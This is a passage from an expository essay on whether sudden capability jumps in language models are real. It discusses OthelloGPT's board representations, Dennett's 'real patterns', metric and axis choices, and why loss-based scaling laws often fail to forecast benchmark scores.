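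One of Hong and Hong's main signs of reorganisation also has a simpler explanation. They counted the correct words in each window of 21 words and divided the variance of this count by its mean. They treat a ratio of 1 as random and a lower ratio as a sign of hidden order. But if each word is correct independently with probability q, the mean is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q. The same ratio for incorrect words is q. As the share of correct words rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio for correct words therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Hong and Hong report this kind of swap as evidence of a transition, but it would happen in any model that learned to spell, however gradually. The sharp rise in word length is better evidence that something changed quickly.

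### What did OthelloGPT learn?

Researchers who can examine a network's internals may still disagree about what they have found. OthelloGPT is a 25-million-parameter transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever being shown a board. The moves don't directly show who holds each square, because a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour.

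*Emergent World Representations* (2022) presented evidence that the network nevertheless represents the board. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. Nonlinear probes recovered the board accurately, while linear ones did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes work well if they label discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. The researchers could also control which moves the network predicted by editing its activity along the directions these probes had found.

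Researchers later studied how the network computes this board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Lin and colleagues found neurons that follow narrow rules. One responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks nearby discs as the opponent's. Findings like this led to the view that OthelloGPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many individually imperfect local rules, instead of one compact procedure for updating the board.

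Singh and colleagues found that short sets of rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. For squares away from the centre, they disabled the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal. This cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases, but in only 0.8% of cases when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore help predict moves made legal by the specific pattern they respond to, but the network usually kept much of its prediction without them, so it must use other mechanisms as well.

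The two readings are largely compatible, because a network can hold an accurate representation of the board and build it from many local rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, support the first part, reporting that seven different language models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the original network's probe results with how accurately the board can be guessed from the moves without ever flipping a disc, and concludes that the case for a board model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

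The dispute matters more for Krakauer and colleagues, because their definition of emergence requires a compressed description, and a large collection of rules may not be one. They also think there is only weak evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose moves. The editing experiments suggest that it does, though they don't rule out other ways of choosing the same moves.

Being able to read the board from a network also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games instead of random legal ones. This version could treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version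 trained on random games did not have this problem.

"Emergent" here means that the network learned the board representation without direct instruction. The experiments don't show whether the representation appeared suddenly, because they mostly examine finished networks. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same probes and edits to checkpoints from throughout training.

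## Are capability jumps observer-relative in the same sense as self-organised patterns?

Some capability jumps disappear when researchers rescore the same answers with a continuous metric. Others remain, and a few coincide with a change that researchers have found inside the network. Someone who accepts Gershenson's account of self-organisation might still say that all of them belong to our descriptions of the models and not to the models themselves. The argument would go like this:

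1. It is worth describing a system at a higher level when this helps someone who is interested in both the higher and the lower level.
2. "Self-organising" is a description of this kind, so whether a system is self-organising depends on how we describe it.
3. A capability jump also appears in a higher-level description, the share of tasks solved, and can be missing from a lower-level one, such as the per-token probabilities.
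4. If a pattern appears in one good description of a system and not in another, it is a feature of the description.
5. Therefore a capability jump is a feature of the description.

The first two premises come from Gershenson, and the rest extend the idea to language models.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is hard to reject because it concerns only when a description is worth using. Drivers prefer maps without contour lines, but their preference doesn't show that the land is flat.

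Premise 2 relies on an inference from what is worth saying about a system to what is true of it, but something can be true without being worth saying. Gershenson sees no use in calling a society self-organising when the question is its average height, yet its members influence one another whatever the question is. The entropy calculation is better support for premise 2, because there whether a system counts as self-organising depends on how an observer groups its states, not on whether the description is useful.

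Premise 3 is true of some jumps. Exact match is a coarse-graining in the strict sense. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 can take 1,999 values, and exact match reduces these, along with anything else a model might write, to right or wrong. But measuring at a lower level doesn't always remove a jump. Baherwani and colleagues found one in the probability of the correct token.

The argument fails at premise 4. A good description can lack a pattern simply because it leaves something out. For example, an observer who records only which room a cat is in will miss that it sleeps less than it used to.

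### Dennett's dots

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains how a pattern can depend on a viewpoint and still be a fact about the world. The article is mainly about whether beliefs exist or are only a useful way to predict what people will do, but it starts with a simpler case. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black squares. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Dennett printed six such pictures with different amounts of noise, and in the noisiest, nobody can see the squares.

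One can send an exact copy by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the squares and any exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

We can estimate the saving roughly using entropy. If a fraction q of the dots are exceptions, listing them efficiently takes about 900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

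| Share of dots that are exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the squares takes only a few more bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, using the squares to describe the dots still saves well over 100 bits. With half of them wrong, it saves nothing for any observer.

Observers do matter in two other ways. First, they differ in what they can detect. We would probably see nothing in a noisy picture converted into a string of digits, and a creature with other senses might notice regularities that we miss. Second, observers choose which pattern to use. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the squares and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do much more calculation. Both make money.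 According to Dennett, there may be no deeper fact about which pattern is right, and the choice is up to the observer. But neither could make money from a pattern that wasn't there. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose followers see patterns that no one has got rich by betting on.

A researcher who scores GPT-3's answers by exact match and one who counts wrong tokens are in the same position as Jones and Brown. The leap the first researcher finds and the steady improvement the second finds are both facts about the same answers, so neither has to concede that only the other is right.

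One objection is that this test accepts too many patterns, since anyone can split data into pattern and noise in endless ways. This is a practical problem for capability jumps, because a researcher who tries enough metrics will eventually find one that shows a jump. Dennett deals with a similar trick, which is to send one of the six pictures by its letter, A to F, using very few bits. A general code needs a name for every possible picture, and those names would be 900 bits long. When someone picks a metric after seeing the results, the bits needed to specify that choice also count towards the length of the description. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, BIG-bench offers up to 88,000 combinations, so it takes about 16 bits to specify which one was picked. Describing the scores as a jump has to save more than that before the jump counts as a pattern.

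Another of Dennett's pictures resembles a metric-made jump quite closely. In it, black dots cluster around five centres and thin out gradually on either side. A program then repeatedly picks a column of three dots at random and gives all three the majority colour. After many rounds the clusters have fairly sharp edges and look much like the noisy squares, although no step in the process drew a square. The edges in the finished picture are real, but they were not in the original clusters. An all-or-nothing metric turns a smooth improvement into a jump in much the same way.

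Dennett thinks it can be sensible to describe both kinds of picture as squares and ignore how they arose. That is fine for predicting more dots from the same source, but riskier for predicting what will happen when the source changes, as it does when a developer trains a larger model.

### From usefulness to existence

Some philosophers let usefulness decide what exists. In *Decoherence and Ontology*, the philosopher of physics Wallace (2011) formulates what he calls "Dennett's criterion", by which whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, above all for explaining and for predicting reliably. Tigers are real by this criterion because zoology can't do without them, since studying them molecule by molecule would be absurdly hard even though they consist of molecules.

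Wallace and Gershenson therefore start from nearly the same idea and reach opposite conclusions. Gershenson thinks usefulness justifies telling a certain story about a system, while Wallace thinks it makes the thing in the story real. Premise 1 is consistent with both views, so it doesn't support the claim that jumps exist only in our descriptions.

Gershenson and Wallace also mean different things by "useful". Gershenson means helpful to a person with a particular interest, while Wallace means reliable for prediction, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A capability jump could pass Wallace's test. Suppose we treat three-digit addition as absent below some model size and present above it. If that division correctly predicts how models on either side do with new sums, new wordings and related problems, it is more than a convenient summary of one graph. If it predicts nothing beyond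 the original test, we have little reason to believe in it.

In other recent accounts, emergence depends on the description used but is not subjective. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, treat emergence as a kind of real pattern, a coarse theory that predicts accurately from far less data than the microscopic description contains. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define it as an improvement in a chosen attribute when moving from a detailed description to a coarser one. The verdict depends on the choice of coarse-graining and attribute, but they call it "determined, not subjective" once these and the rules for which coarse-grainings are allowed are fixed.

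Liu and Zhang show why with two networks of 450 nodes, each of which they group into 9 communities. The coarse version scores higher than the original on three measures of cohesion when the communities are weakly linked, and lower on all three when they form a ring. The amount of simplification is the same, so the difference must come from the networks. Liu and Zhang also point out that looking for the best coarse-graining removes only some of the observer's freedom, because "best" still depends on the attribute.

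The argument should therefore conclude only that whether a set of models shows a jump depends on the description used, and that under any given description it depends on the models. Capability jumps are observer-relative in the same way as the entropy verdicts. Gershenson's later text calls self-organisation a narrative, but the argument does not show that capability jumps are one.

### Present, sharp and unforeseen

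People who say an ability jumped usually mean that larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, that the change was steep, and that nobody expected it. These claims depend on different choices, so it is misleading to ask whether "the jump" is observer-relative as if it were a single claim.

The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, divides the features associated with emergence into objective ones, which belong to the system, and subjective ones, which concern how an investigator thinks about it. McKenzie counts discontinuities as objective, and self-organisation and unpredictability as subjective. On this division, the sharpness of a "sharp and unpredictable" gain is objective, unlike self-organisation, while its unpredictability is subjective. McKenzie admits that the boundary is fuzzy, and adds that researchers have struggled to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities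 in language models.

Whether an ability is present depends on how someone specifies the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes this as

A(s) = E[m(M, x, y)]

where M is the model at scale s, x is a problem drawn from some collection, y is its correct answer, m is the metric and E is the average over the collection. "The model can add" has no definite truth value until someone has chosen the collection and the metric, and has said what score is high enough.

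The prompt is also part of the specification. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition fell by more than half without worked examples. Some researchers therefore discount abilities that show up only with examples. Lu and colleagues, discussed in Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), conclude that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

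Havlík objects that a network does nothing without an input, and that at the level of single neurons nothing distinguishes the instructions, the examples and the problem. An ability that a model shows with examples is therefore as much its own as one it shows without them. That seems right, but the two tests still aren't interchangeable, because someone who plans to use a model without examples needs the lower score, measured without them.

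### What the horizontal axis does to sharpness

The sharpness of a jump depends on the metric and, if there are several runs of each size, on whether one plots their mean or their most common score. It also depends on the horizontal axis. Most graphs of model size use a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, rather than a linear one, where each extra billion parameters does. The curve for GPT-3's three-digit addition is steepest in a different place on each axis.

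| Stretch of the curve | Percentage points gained per doubling | Percentage points gained per extra billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 to 13 billion parameters | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 13 to 175 billion parameters | 19.2 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues placed the jump in the later stretch, while Wei and colleagues placed it at 13 billion parameters, where the earlier stretch ends. Which placement looks right depends on the choice of axis.

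Stretching an axis leaves the models in the same order, and it can't close a true gap, where the score goes from one value to another with nothing in between. But nobody can observe a true gap with a handful of models. Even in physics, as McKenzie notes, strict discontinuities exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system. *From Approximation to Emergence* borrows this idea and treats an ability as a candidate for emergence if the curve for each model is smooth but the curves approach a limit that changes sharply. One could test this by plotting each model's score against, say, the length of the problem and checking whether the drop gets steeper as the models get larger. The GPT-3 results can't show this because they give only one score per model.

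Changing the quantity on the horizontal axis makes a bigger difference than rescaling the axis. When Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. They then redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that "scale" stands for a huge number of interdependent parameters, a huge body of interdependent text, or both, rather than a single quantity like temperature. A scaling curve therefore follows one route through a space with many dimensions. Along the GPT-3 family's route, the number of parameters grew while the amount of training text stayed at 300 billion tokens.

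A change between the same two states can be abrupt along one path and smooth along another. McKenzie's example is the change from liquid to gas. At ordinary pressure, water's density drops abruptly when it boils. But if someone raises the pressure far enough, heats the water and then lowers the pressure again, the liquid becomes a gas with every property changing smoothly. The drop in density at the boiling point is still real, and boiler designers have to allow for it.

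Similarly, when Baherwani and colleagues supplied the attention pattern, their small networks learned the same task without sudden drops in the loss. A claim that an ability arrives sharply is therefore incomplete without a description of what the developers increased and what they held fixed.

### Who was surprised?

Whether a change was unforeseen depends on who was forecasting and what they knew, so two people with different information can disagree about this without either being wrong about the model.

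McKenzie distinguishes several meanings of "unpredictable". One is that nobody can calculate a property of the whole, even from complete knowledge of the parts. Another is that nobody did predict it. Theorists knew the laws governing atoms but failed to predict quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered arrangement that never repeats. They did predict some other new states of matter, such as topological insulators. "Unpredictable" can also mean that tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, as with the weather.

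Most claims about language models concern what people actually predicted. Havlík makes the stronger claim that analysing individual neurons could never reveal what a network will be able to do, so the only way to find out is to train it. He supports this with evidence that networks are sensitive to their starting conditions. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as starting again with completely different weights.

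This would rule out forecasts that start from neurons, but there are other kinds. Havlík notes that physicists had laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas before they could explain them by the motion of molecules. Researchers can also predict pretraining loss without deriving it from single neurons. Sensitivity to the starting weights limits forecasts about a single run, but it leaves open how well someone could forecast the share of runs that will succeed.

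### Must something change inside the network?

Krakauer and colleagues don't think that the shape of a curve can show emergence. They require coarse-grained variables inside the network that screen off its details. A variable Z screens off the details if, for anyone who already knows Z, the details add nothing to the prediction:

P(future | Z, details) = P(future | Z)

Economists try to forecast recessions from interest rates and unemployment, without following every individual. Similarly, one might try to predict what a language model will do from something like its representation of grammatical structure, without tracking single weights and activations.

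By this stand, an abrupt change isn't enough for emergence. An unfinished computer program may fail every test until the programmer adds the last loop, and then pass them all, but nobody would call its success emergent. Emergence doesn't require abruptness either, since the equations of fluid dynamics describe a liquid compactly whether or not anything in it changes suddenly. McKenzie reaches a similar view from physics. Boiling is abrupt, but he counts a gas as different from a liquid only in degree, whereas glasses acquire new properties through a smooth change.

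Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. They reject it as evidence of emergence because simple linear regression can do the same. They find work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In an image-processing network, the error peak coincided with a change in the statistical structure of what the network had learned, which suggests that its internal organisation also changed.

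They ask for so much evidence about the inside of a trained network because they distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as those in physics and chemistry, large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts produce complicated behaviour by following simple rules. Knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, take in a great deal of structured information from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a network individually, so a high score might reflect many separate adjustments and no new organisation.

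Flocks are like language models, and unlike fluids, in that their behaviour depends on earlier adaptation. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours and matches their direction because evolution shaped it to follow these rules, just as training shapes a language model. Krakauer and colleagues accept flocking as emergent because researchers have identified both the rules that individual birds follow and the coordinated movement that results.

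Design complicates this position. Krakauer and colleagues note that engineered systems also screen off details, since a programmer needn't follow electrons, but people rarely call these systems emergent, because someone designed them. If an engineer wrote by hand a network identical to a trained one, the same coarse variables would predict both. If only the trained one counts as emergent, the difference lies in its history, which no one could discover by examining the finished network.

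The requirement also leaves the observer to choose which future behaviour to predict, because a variable screens off details only with respect to a particular behaviour. A representation of grammar might be enough to predict whether a model will choose "is" or "are" but useless for predicting whether it will get a sum right.

Havlík also objects that definitions based on the shape of a curve ignore what happens inside the network. He imagines developers who have only built large models. They could not apply the usual definition, because they would never see small models lacking an ability, yet their models' abilities would have the same causes as those of our models. This is a good reason not to define emergence by model size.

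However, he concludes almost the opposite of what Krakauer and colleagues do. He holds that the abilities of neural networks are emergent because the whole network has them and no single neuron does, and because nobody can deduce them from what the neurons do. That may be true, but it applies equally to the GPT-3 model that got 0.9% of its sums right and the one that got 80.4% right, so it can't help explain the difference between them.

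Neither position settles whether a given jump is real. A network could go from failing a task to succeeding at it by accumulating hundreds of local rules, with no compact description of how it works. It would still have gained the ability to do the task, and that may be all that matters to someone worried about a harmful ability.

### Where the comparison with a flock breaks down

A flock forms over time, as the same scattered birds begin to fly together. A scaling curve compares separately trained models, so a jump from one to the next is more like the difference between a small flock and a large one. Any accident in the training of either model also contributes to that difference. The learning curve of a single training run is a much closer match to a flock forming, because it tracks one network as it changes.

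Phase transitions, the other popular comparison, also differ from scaling. Havlík notes that they depend on a parameter such as temperature, while the number of particles is only a background condition. A researcher can heat and cool the same water repeatedly, but making a language model larger changes the number of its parts, and there is no simple equivalent of cooling it to see whether the ability goes away.

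Capability jumps also differ from self-organised patterns because measuring them requires a test. One can describe the order in a flock by the birds' positions and velocities alone, but a task score also requires an answer key, which someone outside the network has to supply. In the entropy example, the observer sorts the system's states by what they have in common, whereas with exact match the observer sorts a model's outputs by whether they are correct, so the description includes a standard of success.

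The entropy example is more extreme than most disputes about metrics, because one grouping shows order rising where another shows it falling. Exact match and edit distance both show larger GPT-3 models doing better at arithmetic, and differ only in how sudden the improvement looks. Metrics can rank individual answers differently, but they usually show the same overall direction of change.

### Four checks on a claimed jump

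*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes checking a claimed jump against the metric, the slice of data, the prompt and the mechanism.

The metric check replaces a pass-or-fail score with a continuous one wherever possible. Suppose a model has a hidden score on each problem and solves the problem if that score is above 3. The hidden scores follow a bell curve, and their average is 0 for the smallest model and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in size. The share of problems solved then depends on how much the hidden scores vary between problems.

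| Average hidden score | Solved if scores vary widely (standard deviation 1) | Solved if scores vary little (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 100% |

The hidden score rises at the same steady rate in both columns, but the jump is steeper when the problems are alike, because models pass the threshold on most of them at about the same model size. A test with only one kind of problem will therefore tend to show sharper jumps than a varied test scored with the same metric.

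The slice check separates easy problems from hard ones because opposite trends in the two groups can cancel out, as they did in Wu and Lo's results.

The prompt check compares scores with worked examples, without them, and with instructions only. If the jump appears only with examples, the larger model may have improved only at using examples, not at the task itself.

The mechanism check is to look for an internal change that accompanies or precedes the jump, and test it by intervening. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a capability mechanistically emergent if it depends on an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the one in smaller models.

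The metric and slice checks test whether the change is sharp, while the prompt check mainly tests whether the ability is present under other conditions. None of them directly tests whether anyone could have foreseen the change, although an internal measure that moves early might have given a warning. Sharpness also depends on the random seed and the choice of horizontal axis, which these checks leave out, so a careful researcher would repeat the runs with different seeds and plot the results against a second quantity.

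A jump that fails the metric check can still matter to users, such as someone who needs the correct total on an invoice. If a jump fails the mechanism check, it may still have a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

The table below applies the three claims to three examples. The metric creates the jump in the GPT-3 results that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, and random seeds create the jump in Zhao and colleagues' small addition networks. In the third example, the jump comes with a known internal change, the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues followed through training.

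| Jump | Is the ability present? | Is the change sharp? | Was it unforeseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-made: four-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes in the largest model, with two worked examples in the prompt. Smaller models also score above chance on a larger test. | Yes by exact match, no by edit distance on the same answers. | Exact-match scores on a small test give no warning. Edit distance shows steady progress, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not use it to forecast. |
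| Seed-driven: adding long numbers in small networks | In some runs of a given size and not in others. | Yes for the most common score. The mean rises more gradually, though highly successful runs first appear abruptly. | Nobody could be sure about a single run. Someone with hundreds of runs at that size could estimate the odds. |
| Known internal change: induction heads | Yes once the heads have formed, in models with more than one layer. | Yes, within a short early period of training and on a continuous loss. | Muşat and colleagues can predict how the timing depends on context length, but only in a simplified transformer. |

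## Why do smooth small-scale measures often fail to forecast task scores?

If the metric alone created capability jumps, a forecaster could still predict task scores in two steps. They would first fit a scaling law to the losses of small models and extend it to the large one, then convert the predicted loss into a task score with a link function, a curve fitted to existing models.

A forecast can go wrong in predicting the loss or in converting that loss to a task score, and if the score changes steeply with loss, the conversion magnifies any error in the predicted loss. If the score rises from 20% to 80% while the loss on the answers falls from 1.2 to 1.0, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the forecast by 15 percentage points.

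### Wrong answers gain probability too

All three researchers behind the 2023 argument about metrics later took part in a study of where the conversion fails. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested checkpoints from five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a loss into a mark:

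1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Award a point if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step they measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute across the checkpoints of one model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at step 1. Step 2 doesn't change the order of the checkpoints, so the rank correlations stayed the same. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

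The damage starts at step 3 because that is where the wrong options come in. Here is an invented question with four options, answered by three models of increasing size:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
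| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Point awarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct option's probability rises with each increase in model size, so its loss falls from 2.3 to 1.6 to 0.7. But the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rises even more. A forecaster who had extrapolated the correct option's probability perfectly would still not have predicted this error.

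As models learn what a plausible answer looks like, they often assign more probability to wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, but only loosely. For the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

Replacing accuracy with the Brier score made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it hardly improved the correlation with compute here, because the Brier score also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options. In the invented example, the squared errors summed over all four options (lower is better) go from 0.36 to 0.62 and then to 0.06. Even with a continuous metric, a forecaster needs the probabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and those need not change steadily with model scale.

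Schaeffer and colleagues add that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. Accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability on each question, so the average probability of the wrong options isn't enough to calculate it. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

Their argument shows that a forecaster can't calculate a benchmark score from average probabilities. But the score itself may still change smoothly, since an average over many questions can be smooth even when the results on single questions are not. In that case, a forecaster could extrapolate the score directly.

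### How often does a simple curve fit?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how regular whole-task scores are. They went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 and looked for a relation of the form

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss on a validation text, and a, b and c are constants. This makes the score a straight-line function of the transformed loss, which is easy to extend. They found a close fit on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then broke upwards.

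Small changes in setup could alter the trend. Researchers compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases, and only the text used to measure loss had changed.

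They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered a narrow range of losses.

The BoolQ case suggests that some of the other 61% of tasks might look regular if a wider range of models were tested, so 39% isn't a fixed property of language tasks. Lourie and colleagues say that scaling laws are unreliable "under current practice" and that better techniques might help. Still, a forecaster who assumes that a simple curve will fit a given task will probably be wrong.

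The best counter-evidence comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and related accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula on smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Predicting a loss first and then converting it worked less well, because the errors of the two stages compound.

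This success came under favourable conditions. All the models had the same design and the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. The researchers also left out any result less than five percentage points above chance, because low scores were too noisy.

GPT-3's three-digit addition would have met none of the formula's conditions. Only the two largest models scored more than 5%, so a forecaster with the six smallest would have had nothing to fit. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters fell from 2,400 in the smallest to under 2 in the largest. The largest model also used about 26 times as much compute as the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the largest of those six. The formula works once an ability has started to show, but people worry about forecasting abilities before that point.

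### Small models are hard to tune

The problems described so far arise in the second step, converting loss to score. The first step can also fail if the small models are worse than they need to be.

Developers choose settings before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments: Are We There Yet?*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many random combinations of these settings at each model size. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

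Small models need such a long search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger. Trying only a few settings makes small models look worse than they are, by an amount that varies from size to size, which can hide or distort the trend.

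The search is practical because small models take little compute to train. One training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, if the amount of data grows in proportion to model size.

Thorough tuning doesn't make distant forecasts safe, though. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart further out. The reason is the scaling law's floor, which is hard to estimate before the curve starts to level off. Take two invented laws, with x as the size of the model relative to the smallest one tested:

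1.5 + 1.5·x^(−0.2)  and  1 + 2·x^(−0.141)

From x = 1 to x = 10, they differ by at most about 0.01, less than the noise in many experiments. At x = 10,000, the first gives a loss of 1.74 and the second 1.55.

The same difficulty arose when they compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a steady range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves crossed and one design eventually overtook the other, but when they assumed a shared floor, the design that had been overtaken now stayed ahead. They chose between the designs by considering which was easier to tune and which scaled better near the range of the data.

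Their experiments repair the forecast of the loss. Someone who wants a task score still has to convert it.

### Same data, same loss, same ability?

Lourie and colleagues compare designs by loss alone instead of predicting task scores. They rely on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). It holds that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design.

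*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints from models that differed in pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer, size and training settings. For each combination, it plotted the loss on test questions against the loss on general text. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the other factors had little effect.

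Four of their models are a clear example of this. Each has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a quite different kind of network. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web text, with FineWeb-Edu filtered for educational content.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Loss on correct MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|
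| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 |

All four models predict general text almost equally well. On the exam answers, the architecture hardly matters, but the models trained on C4 have more than twice the loss of the others. A link function fitted to one group would therefore give badly wrong forecasts for the other.

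Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss only on the correct answer, which leaves out the wrong options. One of their Mamba models never beat guessing on ARC Challenge, even though its loss there followed the curve. Models with equal loss on the correct answers may therefore differ in ability, and Lourie and colleagues' argument requires equal ability.

Other results partly fill the gap. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that, on each of six tasks, Pythia models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a single curve for average accuracy on five benchmarks, across model sizes and several methods of stretching limited data. But where small models scored close to chance, as in maths and programming, it replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer.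 The link between loss and task score therefore has the least support for abilities that have not yet appeared.

A lower pretraining loss also doesn't always mean better task scores. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained networks that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They trained all the networks on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss and improved answers to trivia questions. Performance on school maths problems improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't remove the difference. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already found, in experiments with artificial languages, that larger models could outperform smaller ones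 with the same loss.

Even where loss corresponds to task performance, it only lets researchers compare models. Two models with a loss of 1.8 should do equally well, but no one can tell how well until at least one such model exists. Lourie and colleagues accept this limitation, and recommend loss to researchers who want to improve a model but don't need to predict what it will be able to do.

### Does the forecast survive later training?

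After pretraining, developers typically fine-tune a model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. These steps can raise scores greatly, so an accurate forecast of the pretrained model's scores may not hold for the finished product.

In one controlled setting, pretraining loss remained a very good guide to task scores. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning to train models of four of the sizes on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

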